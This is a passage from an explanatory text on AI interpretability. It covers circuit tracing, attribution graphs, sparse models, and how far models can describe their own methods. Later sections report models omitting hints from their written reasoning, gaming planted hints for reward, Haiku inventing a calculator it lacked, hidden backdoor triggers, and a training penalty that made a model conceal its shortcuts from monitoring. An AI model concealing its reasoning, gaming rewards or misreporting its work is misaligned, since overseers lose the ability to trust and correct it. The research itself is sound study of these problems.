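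Cammarata's essay got an enthusiastic response online, but several researchers thought it claimed too much. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that makes the hard problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay would give the public a false impression of the field. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay uses the word "readable" too loosely.

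Potts's "hunch" is a fair description of the audit percentages but less fair for the retrained image network, and Tigges and colleagues have since added experiments. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be about right because they measure different things, just as a person could know what every component on a circuit board does without knowing what the board is for. Hilton's figure can't be very exact, since there is no agreed way to measure how much of a model people understand.

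Goodfire also has money at stake. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This is a reason to want independent tests, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% claim.

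In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons on practical tasks. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training anything on labelled examples. The neurons were generally better than keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose, much as autoencoder features had been worse than probes. The neurons roughly matched trained methods at changing a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model.

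## How is a proposed rule traced and tested?

Researchers can't tell what rule produced an answer just from knowing what each neuron or feature responds to. A language model may have some neurons for Texas and others for state capitals, but it might not use either when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers therefore look for the circuit behind the answer. They estimate which parts of the model affected the answer and how those parts affected each other, then interfere with the model to test these estimates.

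### Switching parts off and swapping them

The simplest way to intervene is ablation, which means switching off a part of the model. Activation patching is more selective. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one word, copy a part's activation from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use pairs such as "The parents", which should continue with "are", and "The parent", which should continue with "is". Suppose a toy model chooses the verb using two neurons. Neuron P responds to plural nouns and neuron F to words about families:

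score for "are" − score for "is" = 2P + F − 5

| Run | P | F | Difference in scores | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The parents" | 2 | 3 | 2 | are |
| "The parent" | 0 | 3 | −2 | is |
| "The parent", with P copied from "The parents" | 2 | 3 | 2 | are |
| "The parent", with F copied from "The parents" | 0 | 3 | −2 | is |
| "The parents", with F set to zero | 2 | 0 | −1 | is |

Copying P changes the verb, so P carries information about number that the model uses. Copying F has no effect, because F is the same in both runs. Setting F to zero also changes the verb, even though F has nothing to do with number, so ablation can make a part look more relevant than it is. Many researchers prefer mean ablation, which sets a part to its average activation over many texts. F averages 3 over these two prompts, so mean ablation wouldn't change the verb. Patching, however, only reveals what differs between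 the two prompts, so this pair can't show why the model used a form of "be" at all.

A whole circuit needs two tests. Arora and colleagues measure how strongly the model prefers the right verb, then calculate:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

completeness = (everything except the circuit − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

"Nothing" means the preference that remains when every part is set to its average. Suppose the preference is 4 for the whole model, 0.5 for nothing, 3.3 for the circuit alone and 1.2 for the parts outside it. Faithfulness is then 0.8. Completeness is 0.2, which means the parts outside the circuit still produce a fifth of the difference between the whole model and nothing. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, so a low completeness score is good, despite the name.

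Testing every neuron separately would take too many runs, so researchers estimate all the effects at once, using the same calculus as training. For each neuron, they multiply the change in its activation by the effect per unit of a slight increase. In the toy model, P changes by 2 and each unit of increase adds 2, so the estimate is 4, which matches the actual change. The estimate is less reliable when a neuron's effect levels off or depends on other neurons, so it is only a way to find candidates.

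### Tracing influence through a readable copy

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for drawing attribution graphs, which show how a model got from one prompt to one output. The researchers first train a more readable replacement for the model's neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts the output of a layer of neurons from its input, so it replaces part of the calculation. Each feature of the cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for each token.

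The replacement often differs from the original. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement picked the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases, although the test left out tokens that were easy to predict. So for each prompt, the researchers add "error nodes", which make up the difference between the replacement and the original. They also copy the original's attention patterns. The corrected replacement gives the same output as the original on that prompt only because these corrections guarantee it.

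Once the attention patterns are fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum:

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2, and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 1.5. It contributes 3. If a "capital" feature contributes 1, Texas supplies 75% of the input to "say Austin". Now suppose that "say Austin" supplies 60% of the input to the output "Austin", and Texas supplies another 20% directly. The total influence of Texas on the answer is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.65. For a whole graph, the calculation is

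B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A is a table of the direct shares, A² covers paths with two steps, and so on.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program removes the nodes and edges with little influence. This usually removes nine-tenths of the nodes but reduces the amount of behaviour explained by only 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, the default settings left 55 nodes, which accounted for 70% of the important inputs by the researchers' measure. Keeping 236 nodes raised this to 87%. The researchers then manually group features with similar roles.

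*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses these graphs to study Haiku. When the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph shows "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". It also shows a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model. The "Texas" features weakened, while the features for naming a capital barely changed.

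They also ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. When they replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with these, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku works out the state as a separate step. If it had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, changing the state features should not have produced the capital of California.

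Some of the agreement between graphs and experiments is automatic. The researchers hold the model's activations at the altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer have to match the graph's direct connections. They usually try several layers and report the one with the largest effect, and they sometimes have to push features well beyond their normal strength. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's answers.

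Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader test, comparing the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another with the effect of ablating the first. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked all the effects correctly. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change but much worse many layers later.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 feed into a feature for adding numbers of about those sizes, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two paths together give the right answer. (Asked how it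 did the sum, Haiku described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.)

The feature for the pair of digits works like an entry in an addition table. The network needs this intermediate step because a single feature computed directly from the two numbers cannot pick out a sum such as 5. A feature adds a contribution from each number and is active if the total is high enough. If one feature had to detect a sum of 5, its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would together equal its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four contributions are involved. So if it were active for both correct pairs, it would also be active for at least one of the wrong ones.

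Interventions mostly supported this account. Suppressing the last-digit features left most of the size estimate intact, and suppressing the rough-size features left the last digit unchanged. With the "ends in 6" features suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, but Haiku answered 91. The account is right about what each path does, but it doesn't predict every wrong answer.

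The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One example is a table of astronomical measurements, where a period starts at minute 6 and earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number is probably 45. Another is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995, the year volume 36 came out. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Gareth Evans asked for this kind of evidence, in which one cause affects several judgements that the same rule should link.

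Addition is also unusually easy to study, because researchers can check a feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When Ameisen and colleagues looked only at ordinary text, they thought that a feature for adding 6 and 9 detected any sum ending in 5. They would have no complete set of cases for catching such a mistake if the feature were about something vaguer, such as refusing a request.

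### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are among those successes, and even they explain only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Error nodes are one reason for this. They affect other nodes but have no inputs, so they can't be traced back any further. In one test, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. A transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do worst on text this unusual, which is also where people may most want an explanation.

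The method also leaves out how the model determines where to attend. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because it had marked option B as correct, but not how it had identified 1945 as the right year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention to the graphs.

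The graphs normally show only active features, but inactive ones can matter too. Haiku has "unable to answer" features that are active by default until features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku made something up, researchers may need to know why one of these features was inactive.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free version of the method, so other researchers can now test it on models that anyone can download. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies attribution graphs to image generators. The typical rank correlation between the graph's predictions and the effects of ablation was 0.64 for one generator and 0.57 for another.

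### Circuits made of neurons

Transcoders take a lot of work to train, and their errors create the error nodes. Arora and colleagues, from Transluce and Stanford, avoided both problems by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons worked less well than transcoders, but they compared only neurons above a fixed level of activation, which is a cruder way to choose them.

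Two changes made neurons competitive. Arora and colleagues used the activations of individual neurons instead of the numbers a layer produces after mixing them, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also used a better estimate of each neuron's effect. On the task of matching verbs to subjects in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting a neuron again for each token where it matters. Finding how the neurons connect is harder. When the researchers also selected connections, they had to keep about 100,000 of them to get above 80% faithfulness.

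For the question about Dallas, their method found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups matching those in Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The resemblance is partly a result of selection, since they chose the neurons by hand and already knew what Lindsey and colleagues had found. But they also tested each group by changing its strength, and five of the six changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their labels, while the "state" group did not. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state. Encouragingly, a different model, studied through different units, showed the same intermediate step.

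Even so, 257 neurons are a lot to read for a one-word answer. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping and labelling. For each neuron, the program records which words in the prompt activated it and which answers it promoted. It then groups neurons with similar records and has a language model describe each group. Each description is scored by how well another model can use it to predict the group's behaviour. On eight groups from the capitals task, human and machine labels were about equally useful for predicting which words mattered (average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77), but machine labels were better for predicting which answers a group promoted (0.81 against 0.65). This comparison favours the machine somewhat, because the program writes several descriptions and keeps the one that scores best. The program also found groups of neurons behind a prompt that got Llama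 to give harmful medical advice. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also uses language models for the labelling.

### Models built to be readable

Another approach is to train a model so that its circuits are simple from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, which left only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had few connections, which made it harder for training to spread one concept over many neurons.

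The researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they replaced as many parts of the model as possible with their averages while keeping it accurate. The remaining parts formed circuits about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

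The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or, if it is inside another list, two. It gives each opening bracket a signal, averages the signal over the text so far, and chooses two brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the signal is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens averages 0.2, and a simple list with one averages 0.1, so the model gets both right. But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1.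 If this account is right, the model will then wrongly close the list with one bracket.

Gao and colleagues found this mistake in the full model and in ordinary models of similar ability. They could also make the model close a simple list with two brackets by adding unmatched opening brackets to an earlier comment. These results are stronger evidence than the ablation results, because their explanation predicted mistakes on inputs they had not used to find the circuit.

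The main drawback of sparse models is that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the leading models. Making a model sparser makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has simpler circuits and makes better predictions, but the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of such weights while keeping the circuits readable. Each of the three circuits they studied closely also took a researcher about a day to interpret, even though they had chosen those circuits because they looked simple.

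This drawback would matter less if sparse models could help explain ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one. When they translated this change into the ordinary model's activations, that model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The method worked less well in a second example. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be understood individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

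### When is a tested circuit the rule?

More than one circuit can pass these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two layers of three neurons, so the researchers could try every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total. The researchers also started from two possible algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

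A made-up network with four neurons shows how two explanations can both pass. As before, negative activations become zero:

| Inputs x and y | A = x + y | B = x + y − 1 | C = x − y | D = y − x | Output = ½(A − 2B) + ½(C + D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If any output above 0.25 counts as a 1, neurons A and B give the right answers by themselves, and they suggest the rule "at least one, but not both". Neurons C and D also work by themselves, but they suggest "x without y, or y without x". If the only test is whether a pair works alone, either pair looks like the network's method.

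A completeness test would expose the problem, because removing either pair leaves the other working. Méloux and colleagues did not include such a test in their search for circuits, so some of the 85 they found may be spare copies or parts of a larger mechanism. They suggest stricter standards, including that an explanation should justify what it leaves out.

But completeness doesn't determine what a circuit's neurons mean. For example, neuron A takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so it means "at least one input" if every value above 0 counts as "on", but "both inputs" if only 2 does. The researchers rejected interpretations that didn't fit the rest of the circuit, but many usually remained. They also assumed that each neuron must be a yes-or-no gate. It may be more natural to say that A counts the inputs, but allowing such descriptions would add new candidate interpretations as well as remove some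 of the ambiguity.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. Large language models learn far more tasks than a network that only computes XOR, so they may have fewer competing interpretations, but nobody has shown this. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

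#### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise a different problem with tests that look for a chosen algorithm in a network. One such algorithm is "find the state, then find its capital". If someone runs it on Dallas but replaces Texas with California, the state from a run on Oakland, it gives Sacramento. Researchers make the matching swap in the network and check whether it gives the same answer. The algorithm's score is the share of swaps where the two agree.

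To make the swap, researchers need a map between the network's activations and the state they represent. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which have the same limits as linear probes. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that gives the same outputs. Their proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, and that some pattern of activations in each layer can produce each possible output. They consider these assumptions reasonable.

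The result is possible because the map can do the reasoning that the test attributes to the network. If the activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can compute the state from the word "Dallas", even if the network never does. After a swap, the map can produce activations that lead the network to the required capital.

In experiments, complicated maps scored 100% on language models with random weights, even though such models cannot do the task. The task was to finish sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" with the right name. The maps may be doing the computation themselves, much as a powerful probe might compute the Othello board itself, but here even a successful intervention doesn't rule that out.

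#### Ways to narrow the choice

Allowing only linear maps blocks the proof and is a sensible default. But it assumes that networks represent everything relevant linearly. There is evidence that they do not, so a researcher using only these maps may miss a real rule. With no limit on the maps, a researcher will always find whatever rule they look for. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to set a limit between these two extremes.

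Another reply is to prefer shorter explanations and to count the map as part of the explanation. An explanation whose map contains the whole algorithm would then be a poor one. One of Sutter and colleagues' results supports this, since the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as the language models learned the task. However, in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, more than one explanation remained even when simpler ones were preferred. They also ask why anyone should reject a completely different explanation for having one more node.

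Perhaps a single explanation isn't necessary. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model could likewise accept several explanations that make the same predictions. But two circuits that agree on every input so far may disagree on the next one.

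New inputs are therefore the most useful test, especially inputs where the explanation predicts a mistake. The explanation of the bracket circuit passed a test like this. In the four-neuron network, the two explanations predict different outputs when both inputs are ½. Neurons A and B alone give 0.5, which counts as a 1, while C and D alone give 0. The full network gives 0.5, so a researcher who had found only C and D would have wrongly predicted 0.

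## Can the system say what it has learned?

A researcher can spend a day working out one small circuit, so it would save a lot of effort if a language model could explain how it does something. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its own arithmetic is a reason to be cautious about such explanations. When Anthropic's researchers asked it for 36 + 59, it answered 95, and when they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer in that same conversation and instead found the usual two paths, one for the rough size and one for the last digit.

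### Why Haiku gives the textbook answer

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of human writing. That writing contains many explanations of how to add two-digit numbers, most of which involve carrying. A model that predicts such text well will give the same explanation when asked. But it developed its circuit for adding by predicting the answers to sums, and nothing in training forces the explanation to match the circuit.

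Haiku also had no correct description to imitate, because nobody knew its method until researchers traced it. Later training on human ratings probably wouldn't help either, because a rater who reads a clear account of carrying, followed by the right answer, has no reason to mark it down.

Haiku could in principle give a better explanation, because its attention layers can still read activations from earlier in the conversation, when it did the sum. But it would learn to use them only if doing so scored better than repeating the textbook explanation, which already scores well on this question.

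People have a similar problem. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. Jack Lindsey, who worked on the Haiku study, told Scientific American that "maybe humans don't really know how they do math in their heads either".

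### Naming a rule learned from examples

A model that can't describe its method may still be able to state what the method computes. Treutlein and colleagues (*Connecting the Dots*, 2024) trained GPT-3.5 further on 19 simple functions, such as x + 14, or x divided by 3 and rounded down. Each function had a meaningless six-letter name, and a typical training example gave one input and its output. They then asked the model to define a function, without giving it examples in the prompt or letting it reason in writing.

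This training included no definitions, but the model could write one for most of the simple functions. It did worse on functions that both multiplied and added. In a separate run with larger constants, it could define functions like x + 883, which it is less likely to have encountered before. A model might offer "x + 14" for any function, so to rule out lucky guesses, the researchers checked how often it gave each definition for the wrong names. It gave definitions more often for the right names.

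In another experiment, the model was given only the distances and directions between five hidden cities, with names like "City 50337", and known places at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked to identify a hidden city, it named the right one 56% of the time on average. It could also use the answer to pick out food from the right country, giving that food a probability of 57% when the other choices came from neighbouring countries.

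A third experiment used biased coins, where no single example reveals much. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 flips. The trained models were often wrong about the bias when asked directly. But models trained on the 80% coin gave "80%" a higher probability than models trained on the 70% coin, and this difference was enough to identify which coin had been used to train 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4.

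GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt, so the models probably weren't recalling individual examples and working out the rule when asked. GPT-3.5 had apparently formed something like "City 50337 is Paris" during training. However, Treutlein and colleagues chose tasks that would show this ability, and the results varied a lot between runs and prompts. The models did poorly, though better than chance, when the hidden rule was a mixture of two functions and had no name.

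Models can also describe habits they learned in training. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on choices between a safer and a riskier option, where the riskier one was always the correct answer. The examples never described this as a taste for risk, but the model afterwards described itself as risk-seeking. Another model, trained to write code with security holes, reported that its code was insecure. One plausible explanation is that the model already had a representation of risk-seeking people, training strengthened it, and both the choices and the self-description depended on it. This would be the kind of common cause Evans had in mind.

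Betley and colleagues also trained models to show an odd habit only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. These models could sometimes report that they had a trigger, but by default they couldn't say what it was. Similarly, the chick sexers could say what they were sorting for much more easily than which cue they used.

All these successes concern what a model does, whereas Haiku's mistake was about how it does it. A model that correctly defines a function as x + 14 may still do the addition with a collection of rules of thumb that the definition doesn't describe.

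### Rules that models follow but cannot state

Some models fail even to describe what they do. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) gave models strings of five words, each marked true or false according to a simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". The models had to label new strings and then either state the rule or choose it from two options.

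A model might label strings correctly by following a slightly different rule. To reduce this risk, the researchers also used awkward strings, for example with a word misspelled, translated or split by a space. They accepted any stated rule that described the model's labels well, even if it wasn't the one they had in mind. With 64 labelled examples in the prompt, the models did as follows on the three rules that each was best at applying:

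| Model | Choosing the rule from two options | Stating the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Curie (13 billion parameters) | no better than chance | 1% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | no better than chance | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 72% |

GPT-4's result is impressive, but it isn't clear evidence of self-knowledge. The examples were in the prompt, so GPT-4 could have worked out the rule from them, as any other reader could, without any access to the process it had used to label the strings.

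The researchers then trained GPT-3 further until it was over 90% accurate on ten rules, for both ordinary and awkward strings. In 200 attempts to state the rule, it got none right. After they trained it again on correct explanations, it still scored 0% on seven of the ten rules and above 15% on only one. Before this extra training, it had done better than chance on only about half of the rules even when it just had to pick the right one from two.

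GPT-3 was an early model with no special training in following instructions. Sherburn and colleagues think such training accounts for only part of GPT-4's lead, because explaining remained very hard for GPT-3 even after they trained it to do so. By 2025, models were much better at explaining rules that weren't visible in the prompt. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to make choices, such as between two flats, using hidden weights for qualities like natural light and quiet. It could then report the weights with reasonable accuracy. Training it to report some weights correctly also improved its reports about other decisions.

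Even a correct report may come from general knowledge, or from evidence an outsider could use equally well. *Looking Inward* (2024) describes a test for this. The researchers trained one model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained other models on the same data about the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the others did, so it must have used something that wasn't in the data. When the researchers changed its behaviour, its predictions changed too.

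This is good evidence that a model has some private access to itself, but the access may be quite limited. A model can predict its own answer by starting to work it out, without understanding how it does so. The method also failed on more complex tasks.

### Written reasoning as testimony

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This looks more reliable than an explanation given afterwards, because the model can use what it has written to reach the answer. But a trained network produces this reasoning too, and can leave things out or make them up.

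Tracing has shown that Haiku's written reasoning is sometimes accurate and sometimes not. In one problem, Haiku wrote that it was taking the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it had used the square root of 64. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it didn't have one, and the graph suggested that it had guessed. When a user suggested an answer to a problem with the same cosine, Haiku adjusted its intermediate steps so that they led to that answer.

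In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often such omissions happen. They asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. If the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested option, a faithful explanation should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

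They also trained models with reinforcement learning in six settings where a planted hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Following a hint is easy, so a model can do it without writing anything down. In a long calculation, a model may need its written steps as a kind of memory, and the text then has to contain some of the calculation. Written reasoning is therefore likely to be better evidence about tasks that a model can't do without it. But a hint can let a model answer even a hard question without written reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that models mentioned hints less often on a harder set of questions, presumably because a hint is no harder to follow when the question is difficult.

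The number of tasks that require written reasoning may also be shrinking. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier models without writing out its reasoning.

#### A penalty that taught silence

Training can unintentionally make a model's reasoning less informative. In a small Google training run that wasn't part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with taking shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

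Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in some fixed number of tasks at the start, and that the number then grew by the same 26%:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On these assumptions, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. Someone who monitored the model by counting suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. Most of the shortcuts still appeared in the model's reasoning, so the reasoning was still of some use, but it was a worse guide than before.

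Google also compared this with a similar run in which the penalty did not take the model's reasoning into account. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. But this is only one pair of small runs, and the exact percentages could easily differ elsewhere.

A model that can easily follow instructions about what to write in its reasoning may also be better able to leave things out. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any other current model, but nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

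### Checking a report against the activations

A model's reports on its own activations are easier to check when the tester knows what the correct report would be. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) therefore planted known concepts in a model's activations. He recorded how the activations changed when the model encountered a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that pattern to the activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about.

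Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the planted concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 control runs with nothing planted, it never reported detecting anything. The model missed patterns that were too weak, and its output became confused when they were too strong.

Planting a pattern for "bread" tends to make a model write about bread anyway, so naming the concept is less impressive than noticing that something is unusual. The model often reported an injected thought before it had written anything about the concept, so in those cases it couldn't have worked this out from its own text. Lindsey also checked that planting concepts didn't simply make the model more likely to answer yes to any question.

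In another test, he forced an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model usually said the word was an accident. But when he inserted the matching concept into its activations from before the word appeared, it more often said it had meant to write the word, and sometimes made up a reason. Its answers apparently depended on those earlier activations, so altering them could easily mislead it.

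Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* describes the study as evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. That seems fair, provided "can" isn't taken to mean "usually do", since they failed four times in five. The planted patterns are also unlike anything that occurs in normal use, and noticing an injected concept is much simpler than describing the steps of a calculation.

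The work on the Jacobian lens suggests a reason for these limits. Gurnee and colleagues found that the concepts Claude is ready to put into words are only a small part of its processing. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare this part, which sits in a band of middle layers, to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness. In that theory, the brain makes a small amount of information widely available, including for speech, while most processing stays unconscious. If Haiku's adding happens mostly outside the reportable part, Haiku would have little basis for explaining it except what it has read about arithmetic.

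But a system can put a concept into words without understanding itself. In Dehaene and Naccache's description of the workspace theory, self-understanding also requires a system to examine its own states, detect its errors and represent what it does and doesn't know.

#### Translating activations into sentences

Another option is to train a model specifically to describe activations. *Activation Oracles* (December 2025), from Anthropic's alignment blog, describes models trained to answer ordinary questions about their own activations. The researchers copy activations from one copy of a model into the prompt of another, where words would normally go. They train the second copy to answer questions about those activations, such as what the first copy had been told to do, using cases where they know the answer.

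A probe can test only for a property that someone has already thought of, and a sparse autoencoder gives a long list of features that someone still has to interpret. An activation oracle can answer an open-ended question about a model's activations with a sentence. The oracles could also recover information that researchers had trained into a model and that didn't appear in the text it was processing, even though they had not been trained on activations from models altered this way. A trainer could therefore use an oracle to look for information that doesn't appear in a model's output.

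However, the oracle is also a language model, so it can give a fluent answer even when the activations don't support it. It may guess from the topic of the text or, like a powerful probe, work out something the original model never worked out. Training it also has the same problem as training the reporter in the diamond vault, because researchers can reward correct answers only when they know them.

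Researchers can test an oracle's description with the same kind of experiment they use on circuits. If an oracle describes a model as relying on a hint, removing the corresponding part of the activations should change both the description and the model's answer. If only the description changes, it was based on information that the model wasn't using.

### Using a self-report

A self-report is very easy to obtain, so it can be useful as a hypothesis even if it is often wrong. Haiku's report that it carries the one, for example, can be tested. When someone adds 36 and 59 by carrying, the tens digit depends on whether the ones add up to at least 10. If Haiku did this, suppressing its last-digit features should remove the information it needs to choose between an answer in the eighties and one in the nineties. In the experiment, suppressing them left most of its estimate of the answer's size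 intact, which counts against carrying.

Reports about what a model does are easier to test than reports about how the model does it. If a model describes itself as risk-seeking, anyone can offer it a few hundred choices and count how often it takes the riskier option. A report that it has a hidden trigger is harder to confirm, but may give an auditor reason to search for one. A model's silence is much weaker evidence than a report, since models often fail to mention things that changed their answers, and training can make this worse.

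Self-reports are most likely to mislead when a good explanation is already available. A chatbot that learned to tell men's retinas from women's, and was also trained on text about the subject, might say that it looks at the optic disc. It could have taken that explanation from a paper about a different network, and it would sound just as convincing. A sensible test would be to cover the disc in the images and see whether the chatbot's accuracy falls.

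## Can people be taught what the system has learned?

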